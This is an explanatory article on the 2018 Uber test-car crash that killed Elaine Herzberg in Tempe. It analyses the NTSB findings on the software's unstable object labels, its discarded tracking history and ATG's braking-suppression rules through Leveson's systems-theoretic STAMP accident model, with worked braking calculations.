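# Systems-theoretic readings of the 2018 Uber automated-vehicle fatality in Tempe

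## What happened in Tempe, and what is a systems-theoretic reading?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. Federal investigators spent twenty months on the crash, and safety researchers have since used it to try out rival ways of explaining accidents. In some of these, an investigator looks for the part that went wrong. A systems-theoretic reading instead explains the crash as a failure of control within the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations that should have kept the car from hitting anyone.

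### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted it with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that performed the whole driving task on routes ATG had mapped in advance. The system was still under development, so an ATG employee, the operator, sat alone in the car, in the driver's seat, to watch both the road and the ADS and take over in an emergency.

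The route was an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. ATG's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the ADS in control. At 9:58 p.m. she was on her second lap of the evening. The ADS had been in control for about 19 minutes and was driving north on Mill Avenue in the right lane, at roughly the posted 45 mph limit. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

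Herzberg was crossing from the median, a landscaped strip 71 feet wide at that point. A brick pattern on it looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. The ADS first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not correctly predict her path. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

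The case has held researchers' attention because the failure came after the car's sensors first detected something in the road, when there was still time to stop. The NTSB calculated that full braking would have stopped the car from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds, and the first detection came more than twice that long before impact.

### What an automated driving system does

Between a sensor reading and a movement of the brakes, an ADS works through several stages, and it repeats them continuously as the car moves. Uber's car carried one lidar on the roof (a device that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. From their data the system had to:

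1. detect that an object was there;
2. classify it, in Uber's case as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other";
3. track it, which means linking successive detections into one object with a speed and a heading;
4. predict where it would go next;
5. plan a path and speed for the car that avoided it;
6. brake, steer or accelerate to carry out the plan.

Each stage uses the output of earlier stages, so an early error can affect the later ones. For instance, Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its class. If it classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it would normally predict that the object would travel along that lane.

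Developers use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from many examples instead of having a programmer write them, more in some of these stages than in others. They commonly use it for detection and classification, because nobody can write a complete set of rules for telling a person from a bush in camera images or laser returns. They often use it for prediction too. Tracking has traditionally relied on statistical formulas, and planning and braking on rules and limits that engineers choose, although some newer systems learn most of the sequence as a whole. The NTSB says only in general terms that ADS development relies on machine learning, and does not say which stages of Uber's software were learned. Calling Tempe a machine-learning accident therefore requires an inference about the earlier stages. ATG's engineers set the limits on when and how hard the car could brake.

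### What the investigators examined

The NTSB is independent of the departments that regulate transport. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate and does not assign fault or legal liability. Federal law bars parties from using its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Investigators of the Tempe crash focused on five main issues. They studied the limits of the software, especially its handling of people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the braking design, which left emergencies largely to the operator. They also studied the operator's inattention and ATG's safety culture, meaning the shared values, attitudes and practices that shape how an organisation manages safety. Finally, they examined how Arizona and the federal government oversaw automated-vehicle testing. They ruled out mechanical defects and found no evidence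 that fatigue or intoxication had affected the operator.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS as the probable cause, and listed shortcomings at ATG and in Arizona's oversight among the contributing factors. Yet it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to ATG. None concerns the classifier or this particular operator. The probable cause and the remedies can lie in different places without contradiction, but this calls for an account of how they connect, which safety engineers call an accident model.

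### Accidents as chains of events

An accident model is a general picture of how accidents happen, and every investigator brings one to the evidence, whether or not they spell it out. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that these models impose patterns on accidents and influence which data investigators collect and which factors they list as causes. Her paper is the founding statement of the main approach discussed here.

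The oldest family of models treats an accident as a chain of events. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, gives the 1931 domino model as the classic example. In that model, each event triggers the next until somebody gets hurt, and the investigator looks for the event to remove. Stanton writes that methods based on this idea tend to search for faulty components and stress human error. Leveson accepts that chain models work well for losses that begin with a broken physical part and for relatively simple systems, but she objects to using them for other accidents.

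Leveson's first objection is that the facts don't determine where the chain starts. An investigator of the Tempe crash could start with the operator, who looks down at a phone, does not see Herzberg and does not take over before the car hits her. The investigator could also start with the software, which misclassifies Herzberg, predicts the wrong path and recognises the emergency too late to avoid hitting her. Both chains are accurate. Leveson holds that the choice of a "root cause" depends on when the investigator decides to stop working backwards, and that an investigator who wants to assign blame often stops on reaching somebody suitable. Her example is an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot entered the letter R for a radio beacon named Rozo, the flight computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven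 explanations of that one link, any of which would complete the chain, including pilot error, the design of the computer and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases.

The other objection is that some accidents involve no broken part. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of both catalyst and cooling water. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. One day, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling when a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox. The software sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. Every component had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have helped.

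Parts of the Tempe case resemble the reactor very closely. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and in the last second or so it handled the emergency as ATG had designed it to. The misclassification fits the comparison less well. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, maintains that software does not "fail" as a valve does; it causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe. This is persuasive for the reactor, where somebody wrote the instruction to freeze the settings. But no developer intended the software to label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, and if a classifier learned from examples, there may be no written instruction that produced the label. A learned component falls somewhere between a valve that breaks and a program that follows a bad specification, so Tempe is a harder test of the theory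 than most of the accidents it grew out of.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), whose basic unit is a constraint instead of an event. On this view, accidents happen when a system does not adequately enforce the constraints that keep its behaviour safe. Component failure can be one cause of this, and STAMP adds others.

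A household thermostat illustrates the vocabulary. The thermostat is a *controller*, a thing or person that directs a process, here the heating of the house. Its *control action* is switching the boiler on or off. The reading from its thermometer is *feedback*, information about the state of the process. The thermostat also needs a *process model*, a representation of the process's current state and how that state can change. A thermostat's model may hold only one or two variables, as Leveson remarks, while air traffic control needs an enormous one. A *safety constraint* is a condition the system must never violate. For this house, one such constraint is that the water pipes must not freeze.

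Suppose the thermostat hangs in a sunny hallway. It measures the hallway correctly and the boiler responds to every command, but because the hallway is warm, the boiler stays off and the pipes in a north-facing bedroom freeze. No part is faulty, but the process model (the house is warm) does not match the house. The owner could improve the model, for example with a second thermometer in the bedroom, or leave it alone and add a rule that the boiler runs for an hour whenever the temperature outdoors drops below freezing. The rule enforces the constraint even when the model is wrong. Much of the argument over Tempe is about which of these two kinds of remedy was missing.

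People have process models, as software does, and engineers usually call the human ones mental models. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) describe the process model as an imperfect reflection of reality that may be inaccurate or wrong. A person who supervises an automated controller needs one model of the process and another of the automation. The operator in Tempe needed a model of the road and a model of what the ADS would and would not do in response to it. A controller with a correct process model can still choose a bad action, because the rule it uses to choose an action from the model may be flawed.

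Controllers can also control other controllers. Managers direct operators, companies direct managers, and governments direct companies. Each sets constraints on the level below and receives feedback about whether those constraints are being met. This hierarchy of people, organisations and machines is called a *control structure*. The table shows the simplest version for the test car, from the highest level down, using facts from the NTSB.

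| Controller | What it directed | Control actions open to it | Feedback open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona and the federal regulator | ATG's testing on public roads | Rules for testing, power to suspend it, vehicle safety standards, guidance | Applications and safety reports, had they required any; crashes |
| ATG as a company | Supervisors, and the design of the ADS | Routes, speed limits, staffing, policies, software settings | Data and video from test drives, incident records |
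| Supervisors | Operators | Coaching, spot checks, discipline | Video from a camera facing the operator, reports from colleagues |
| Operator | The ADS and the car | Braking, steering, accelerating, switching the ADS off | Her own view of the road, a tablet display, audible alerts |
| ADS | The car | Braking, steering, accelerating | Lidar, radar and cameras |

The operator and the ADS both appear directly above the car, since either could brake it. The operator could see the road through the windscreen, so she did not depend on the software to learn what was ahead. ATG could influence the car through its supervisors and the operator, or by changing what the ADS was able to do. Leveson draws separate hierarchies for developing a system and for operating it, and in aviation different companies often run them. ATG ran both, so it could respond to a known weakness in the software with either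 better software or closer supervision.

The controllers in these rows also act at very different speeds. The ADS could act within a fraction of a second and an attentive operator within a second or two, while a supervisor reviewing video might need days and a government months or years. Leveson observes that people low in such a structure usually act closest in time to the accident. An investigator who works backwards from the impact will therefore reach the operator and the software first, and may well stop there.

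A hierarchical diagram of this kind leaves things out. Stanton objects that STAMP assumes a hierarchy, though relations between organisations are not always hierarchical, and that the physical environment is harder to represent in it. The Tempe crash supports both objections. Volvo had built its own automatic emergency braking into the car, which brakes without the driver when a collision is near, and had made it possible for ATG to have this braking switch off whenever the ADS was driving. As a supplier, Volvo was neither above nor below ATG. The diagram also has no row for the brick pattern on the median or for Herzberg, whose decision to cross was part of what happened. An analyst can add all of them, but the basic diagram does not prompt anyone to do so.

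The Tempe crash can be explained by the parts that made errors or by the structure that was supposed to stop those errors from killing someone. A component explanation locates the accident in a part that performed badly, such as the classifier that never recognised a pedestrian or the operator who was not watching. A control-structure explanation locates it in missing or inadequate constraints, control actions and feedback among the parts. Applying STAMP cannot by itself show which explanation is better, because anyone who looks for inadequate control will nearly always find some. Leveson's warning that accident models impose patterns applies to her own model as much as to the domino model. A fairer test is to go through the crash row by row and ask what a change at each point would have done, both for Herzberg and for the next person the software misread.

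## Why did the software never predict that she would cross?

Uber's ADS tracked Elaine Herzberg for 5.6 seconds but never predicted that she would walk in front of the car. It had her position roughly right throughout. For most of that time, however, it had no usable record of how she was moving, so it relied on assumptions about how vehicles, bicycles and unidentified objects behave. The failure came partly from unstable labels, which a machine-learning model probably produced, and partly from the rules engineers had written about what to do with a label.

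### What the ADS recorded

When the car's radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 10 feet out from the median, where two left-turn lanes begin to form. She still had to cross the left through lane, 13.6 feet wide, to reach the car's lane. The table covers the time from that detection until the ADS recognised an emergency, using data from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. Each row marks a change, and each label or predicted path applied until the next row.

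| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the ADS predicted | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left through lane | No |
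| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Fully |

Investigators built the timeline by playing back sensor data that ATG supplied. Data from Volvo's own recorders matched ATG's record of how the car had moved, but the software's object labels come only from ATG's logs.

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle and estimated her speed. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the ADS treated her as a new object of unknown type and velocity. A second after that, it classified her as a vehicle again. Once that classification had lasted 0.3 seconds, the ADS predicted that the vehicle would continue along the left through lane. For the next 1.1 seconds the classification kept changing, and the prediction changed with it, alternating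 between a stationary object and a vehicle moving with the traffic. The ADS then classified her as a bicycle, which it predicted would stay still and, a tenth of a second later, predicted would travel along the left lane.

None of these predictions has her moving across the road. In STAMP terms, the controller was receiving feedback, but its process model was wrong about how the situation could change. The ADS therefore detected no conflict until she had begun to enter the car's lane.

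At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label was "other" again, so the ADS predicted that she would stay where she was and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan remained workable for only 0.3 seconds. At 1.2 seconds the label returned to "bicycle" and the ADS predicted, for the first time, an object fully in the car's path. This prediction was correct, but the software had placed a bicycle in the lane and had not predicted that a person would walk across it. The braking rules then applied, starting with a one-second pause that ATG called action suppression.

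### Detection and recognition

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well in complete darkness as by day. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, pointed this out in IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*, the same month police released the dashcam video. Even so, people often reduce the crash to a car that did not see the pedestrian. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), a paper from about two months after the crash, calls it shocking that Uber's systems were "unable to detect the pedestrian". The video makes this reading seem plausible, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. Goodall listed three ways the system might have failed: it might never have detected her, it might have detected her but taken her for something harmless, such as a bush, or it might have classified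 her correctly but got her movements wrong.

The NTSB's data show that the ADS detected her. It reported no sensor or system failure, and from 5.6 seconds before impact it registered an object at about the right place, but it gave that object the wrong label and the wrong path. The labels included vehicle and bicycle, which a self-driving car has as much reason to avoid as a pedestrian, so misclassification alone would not have made the car hit her.

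Another early explanation, leaked to the news site The Information, was that Uber's software had dismissed Herzberg as a "false positive", like a sensor ghost or blowing debris. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, wrote in 4brad's *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* that the investigators' first report did not mention this. Their final table contains no such label either, although the label "other" had much the same effect while she was outside the car's lane.

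### The rules about memory and goals

Once the software has linked several detections into one object, it can calculate the object's speed and direction from its stored earlier positions, called its *tracking history*. Matt Ranney of ATG said in a 2018 conference talk, *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, that the aim is to track an object over time "as the same object".

Uber's software combined this history with a *goal*, the destination or behaviour it assumed for an object of a given class. The goal for a vehicle, for example, could be to follow its lane, and a bicycle in a lane could receive the same goal. Three further rules determined how the software handled Herzberg.

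When an object's label changed, the ADS stopped using its tracking history and predicted a path from the new label and the current position. The NTSB gives no reason for this reset. A plausible one is that a new label can mean the tracker has jumped between objects, say from a parked car to a person stepping out from behind it, and then the old positions would be misleading. But an object whose label kept changing never built up a tracking history that the ADS could use to predict its path.

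The ADS assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" because it had no basis for predicting where an unidentified object was heading. It treated these objects as stationary and classified one as a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.

The ADS didn't assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still use a person's observed velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it continually classified them as a pedestrian.

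The NTSB writes that the ADS could detect and identify pedestrians, but the software could not give a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. This rule lies behind another common summary, that nobody had programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers, although "jaywalker" was never one of the classes. The NTSB helped to start that summary by writing that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Fortune (2019) quoted the phrase, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces an account in which the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker". The Board's sentence does not separate the label from the goal, and leaves it unclear whether the missing crosswalk affected the label at all. Its later analysis lists the failed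 classification, the reset and the missing goal as separate reasons for the wrong path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* came closer to the facts in reporting that the car could not recognise all pedestrians, though that describes only the label.

ATG almost certainly knew that people cross away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to scan for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered real jaywalkers during test drives.

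The rules left very few ways for the ADS to predict Herzberg's path correctly. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it would normally predict that she would travel along the lane. If it classified her as "other", it would predict that she would stay in place. If it had classified her as a pedestrian only for an instant, it would have had neither a goal nor a tracking history for her. A steady pedestrian classification could have produced a crossing path, but the ADS never classified her as a pedestrian.

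The rules are the investigators' summary of the software, and the recorded data do not match them exactly. Under these rules, the software could immediately give a newly relabelled bicycle a lane-following goal. That seems to have happened at 1.2 seconds, but at 2.6 seconds the ADS first predicted that the bicycle would stay still, and predicted movement along the lane a tenth of a second later. The NTSB notes that prediction depended on numerous factors beyond those it describes.

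### A worked example

A simplified calculation shows what was lost in the reset. It assumes that a person walks straight across the road at a steady 1.4 metres per second, a pace chosen for illustration, and that a car two metres wide will hit her with the middle of its bumper. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software changed Herzberg's label to "bicycle", this person is 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64 metres to the left of the point of impact, in the left through lane.

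Suppose the software has kept her history. Half a second earlier she was 4.34 metres from the point of impact, so she has covered 0.70 metres in 0.5 seconds, which is 1.4 metres per second towards the car's path. If she carries on, her distance from the point of impact after another *t* seconds will be

3.64 − 1.4*t* metres.

She enters the car's path, coming within a metre of its centre line, after 1.9 seconds. She reaches the centre line after 2.6 seconds, just as the car arrives. The software can predict the collision while the car is still about 50 metres away, more than twice the distance it needs to stop under full braking.

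Now suppose the change of label has erased the history. The software has one position, 3.64 metres to the left, and no speed. If it assumes she is standing still, it predicts she will still be there when the car arrives. If it assumes she is a bicycle following the lane, it predicts she will be further up the road but still 3.64 metres to the left. In both predictions the side of the car passes 2.64 metres clear of her, so neither gives a reason to slow down.

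Her exact pace makes little difference. Traffic engineers time "walk" signals for 3.5 feet (about 1.1 metres) per second, according to IEEE Spectrum, while the positions and lane widths in the NTSB's report suggest that Herzberg averaged nearer 1.7 metres per second. At either speed, a prediction based on her past positions shows a collision, while one based on a single position shows a clear road. The calculation didn't require advanced methods either. In *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets*, ATG's own researchers Chou, Lin and colleagues (2019) list constant velocity as one of two motion models that most existing trackers used. They criticise both models for ignoring the surroundings and therefore failing over longer periods, but 2.6 seconds is a short period.

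The ADS could still have predicted her path with the wrong label, because an object moving sideways at walking pace will reach the next lane whatever its label. But the ADS discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed, so the prediction depended on the label staying the same. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the ADS repeatedly began to build a history and then discarded it.

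The reset does not explain everything. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds the label stayed at "bicycle", which gave the ADS up to a second of unbroken history, long enough for the person in the example to walk about a third of a lane's width. The predicted path still ran along the left through lane. Apparently the assumption that bicycles follow lanes outweighed the evidence that this one was moving across, though this is an inference from the table. If so, keeping the history might not have been enough unless engineers also let it override the goal. A jaywalking goal would not have helped Herzberg by itself, because it would have applied only to pedestrians and the ADS never labelled her as one.

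### Which parts were learned

The investigators do not say which stages were learned, so the best evidence comes from Ranney, who worked on ATG's simulation systems. Ranney's slides from a conference on 6 March 2018, twelve days before the crash, list perception, prediction, planning and controls as separate stages. In the talk published that June, Ranney described perception, the stage that labels and tracks objects, as "mostly learned models", trained on scenes in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Prediction combined hand-coded algorithms and learned models.

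The unstable labels therefore very probably came from a learned component. Ryan et al. (2024) write in *What's my role?* that machine-learning components also predicted the trajectories, which is consistent with Ranney's description. But the reset and the goals look like hand-coded instructions, and the NTSB treats them as features of the system's design.

It is still unknown why the classifier never settled on "pedestrian." According to IEEE Spectrum, most experts suspected early on that a person pushing a bicycle hung with bags produces an unfamiliar pattern of laser returns. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

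Other tracking software also changes the labels it gives objects. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a classifier that moved through several labels for one object as its estimate of the object's size grew. The researchers judged each track by the label it had held for most of its duration, and 47 of 48 were correct. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the sensor, whom the classifier labelled a pedestrian. They suggest giving the classifier more memory, so that it favours the most probable class over the whole track. Their system kept an object's track when its label changed, whereas Uber's reset it. More memory could not have led Uber's software to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, because it never gave her that label, but it might have kept one wrong label on her long enough to show which way she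 was going.

ATG's own researchers criticized hand-written prediction. In *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving*, published five months after the crash, Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) write that such models often rely on unrealistic assumptions, for example, that traffic always follows lanes. They trained a neural network on 240 hours of driving data from Pittsburgh and Phoenix. The network learned from pictures of the map and surrounding traffic that vehicles usually keep to their lanes, and it could also handle exceptions.

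Learned prediction would probably not have saved Herzberg. In vehicle tests reported by Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, a standard filter that projects an object's current motion forward was off by 0.54 metres one second ahead and 10.58 metres six seconds ahead. A learned model that predicts a single path was off by 0.34 and 4.14 metres. The improvement in metres is far larger at six seconds than at one, but the example above needs a forecast of only 2.6 seconds. The learned models also relied on an existing tracker for their inputs, including each object's velocity and heading. If that tracker had just discarded an object's past, a neural network would have had little more information than the written rules did. And because Djuric and colleagues built their model for vehicles, and Chou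 and colleagues later built theirs for pedestrians and bicyclists, a wrong label could still have assigned her to the wrong model.

### ATG's changes and its own test of them

Before returning to public roads in December 2018, ATG changed its software to keep using an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. The new software could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

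ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software and gave the NTSB the result. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and, by the NTSB's account, prevented the crash.

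The result deserves some caution because the developer ran the test itself and already knew the case. Ranney describes ATG's normal use of such recordings with the example of a test car that had planned to pass too close to somebody opening a car door. Engineers labelled more data, retrained the software and ran the new version on the same recordings. This is a sensible way to confirm that a known fault has been fixed. The investigators do not report whether ATG prepared for the Tempe recording in the same way. If it did, success on that recording is weak evidence of how the software would treat another person pushing a bicycle.

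The test also cannot show which change mattered. The September version had the new prediction rules and other changes, and it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the version in the car never did. Even the old rules allowed for a crossing path if an object was consistently classified as a pedestrian. To find out whether better rules could have made up for a poor classifier, ATG would have had to run the new prediction software on the labels from the night of the crash, and the NTSB does not report that it did.

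## Why did the car not brake?

Uber's ADS recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg but never braked hard. The usual explanation, that Uber had "disabled" emergency braking, merges three design decisions. ATG set Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. It programmed the ADS to withhold braking for one second after detecting an emergency. It also barred the ADS from braking hard when that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. ATG made these decisions for different reasons and later had to reverse each one separately.

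### The three decisions

Volvo sold the XC90 with City Safety, which uses radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals ahead. It first warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver neither brakes nor steers away. Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB two reasons for switching City Safety off while the ADS was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if City Safety and the ADS both sent braking commands.

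ATG told investigators that it used action suppression, the one-second delay, because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the ADS would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. During that second, the ADS checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

The third decision governed what the ADS did after the second of checking. ATG capped the ADS's braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (g). It also capped *jerk*, the rate at which braking could increase, at 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). If braking within these limits could still prevent the collision, the ADS braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as the limits allowed to make the impact less severe. The NTSB reports no separate reason for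 this rule. Fear of false alarms may also explain it, although a hazard that remains after a second of checking is less likely to be false.

The second and third decisions also interacted. ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take more braking, or a faster build-up of braking, than the limits allowed. Suppression therefore began only when the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the car would be even closer when it ended a second later. The ADS could then brake hard only if the situation had eased, for instance because the other road user had moved away. If an obstacle stayed in the car's path, the two rules together prevented hard braking. The NTSB does not state this explicitly, but its description of the design implies it.

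### How three decisions became one

The confusion goes back to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, released in May 2018, a year and a half before the final report. On its second page, the NTSB wrote that all of Volvo's driver-assistance functions were disabled while the computer was in control. Further down the page, it cited Uber as saying that emergency braking manoeuvres were not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". A footnote makes it fairly clear that the second statement is about Uber's own software. But the Board had not yet described action suppression and gave no reason for switching off Volvo's system, so readers had only one stated reason for why two braking systems did not brake.

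Journalists immediately conflated Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) with Uber's own system. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), a Bloomberg story, applied the "erratic behavior" explanation to Volvo's AEB. Shepardson (2018), in *Uber disabled emergency braking in self-driving car*, reported for Reuters that Uber had disabled "an emergency braking system" even though the car had identified the need to brake. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* states that Volvo's system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, but Volvo's system was off and Uber's made that determination.

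The final report gives the time of recognition as 1.2 seconds before impact, rather than the preliminary report's 1.3, and the threshold for an emergency as 7 m/s² rather than 6.5. The preliminary report also states that the system "is not designed to alert the operator". According to the final report, ATG had designed the ADS to sound an alert, but only after suppression had ended and only if the permitted braking could not prevent the crash.

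The NTSB eventually reported that ATG had removed Volvo's system because of a compatibility problem and replaced it with one whose braking was more restricted. The Board criticized ATG for not replacing the full capabilities of the system it removed. The merged version makes it look as if ATG turned off a proven safety product because the product braked too often.

### The last 1.2 seconds

The ADS recognised the hazard only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the point where it would hit Herzberg. To stop in that distance, it had to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s². Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. The brakes could therefore still just have stopped the car in time, but the ADS was not allowed to brake that hard.

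In STAMP's terms, the controller finally had a process model good enough to act on, which placed an object in the car's path. The problem now lay in the rules it used to choose a control action. Under those rules it began action suppression, a one-second period in which the operator was supposed to act. No alert sounded when the period began, so she had no signal that it had started.

The car did slow during that second, from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, because the ADS was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection, not because of Herzberg. The ADS had generated the plan for that turn 3.6 seconds before impact.

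Suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with about 3.5 metres to go. The permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, so the ADS sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the slowdown began before the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Even full braking from the moment suppression ended would only have reduced the impact speed from the recorded 39 mph to about 36 mph.

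### How much difference braking could have made

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the impact speed under other braking rules, applied from the moment the ADS recognised the emergency. This simplified calculation, which is not the NTSB's, ignores the time computers and brakes need to respond, so real impact speeds would have been somewhat higher.

Averaging the recorded speeds over the last 1.2 seconds gives a distance to impact of about 22.3 metres. The starting speed, 43.2 mph, is 19.3 metres per second. For a car that brakes steadily at *a* over a distance *d*, the final speed *v* follows from

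*v*² = 19.3² − 2*ad*.

With *a* at ATG's cap of 7 m/s² and *d* at 22.3 metres, *v*² is 372 − 312 = 60, so *v* is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph. With *a* at 9 m/s², the car stops after 20.7 metres, about 1.6 metres short of Herzberg.

The 17 mph figure assumes that the brakes reach their cap instantly, which the jerk limit did not allow. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², but the car covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.24 seconds. The car loses 2.5*t*² metres per second in *t* seconds of build-up, so by then it has lost only 3.8 metres per second and is still travelling at about 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted after the crash, the brakes would reach the cap in 0.35 seconds and the impact speed would be about 23 mph.

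| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened (recorded) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | stops just short |

The second row is the most sensitive to its assumptions. The car was already slowing gently for its turn, and if the build-up starts from that deceleration rather than zero, the impact speed is about 30 mph.

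Humphreys, quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, had estimated from the preliminary report that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in 1.3 seconds. This matches steady braking at about 6.5 m/s² for exactly 1.3 seconds. But a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot, so it has more time to slow down. Over the distance the car actually had, the same braking gives an impact at about 17 mph. For the same reason, a car that needs 2.1 seconds to stop, by the NTSB's calculation, could have stopped for somebody it would otherwise have hit in 1.2 seconds.

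Removing action suppression alone would have changed little, although it gets much of the blame for the crash. The ADS would have applied its next rule immediately, calculated that the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown a second earlier. *Reality check* (2018), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, puts a driver's best-case reaction time at about one second, which would have left the driver 0.2 seconds to brake. Removing only the ban on softening a crash would have done even less, since the ADS would have started to brake in the last 0.2 seconds, and the jerk limit would have kept it from slowing by even 1 mph. If ATG had removed both rules but kept the jerk limit, the impact speed would have been the 35 mph in the table, or 30 mph on the more favorable assumption.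 ATG would have had to raise the jerk limit too for a much slower impact.

If the ADS had recognised the danger earlier, these rules would not have mattered. Within its braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from its current speed, so it had to recognise the danger about 2.2 seconds before impact. A simple projection of a steadily walking person's path could have predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before impact. The permitted braking was still enough then, so the situation would not have counted as an emergency and suppression would not have started. ATG's braking rules were workable for hazards the software predicted in time but gave little protection when it was late, and the NTSB argues that a developer has to expect an experimental system to be late sometimes.

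### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

Volvo's AEB is the part of the braking design most relevant to whether the failure lay in a component or in the structure around it. It was a second controller with its own radar, camera and process model, and it could have applied the brakes however the ADS had classified Herzberg. It plays the same role as the freezing-weather rule in the thermostat example.

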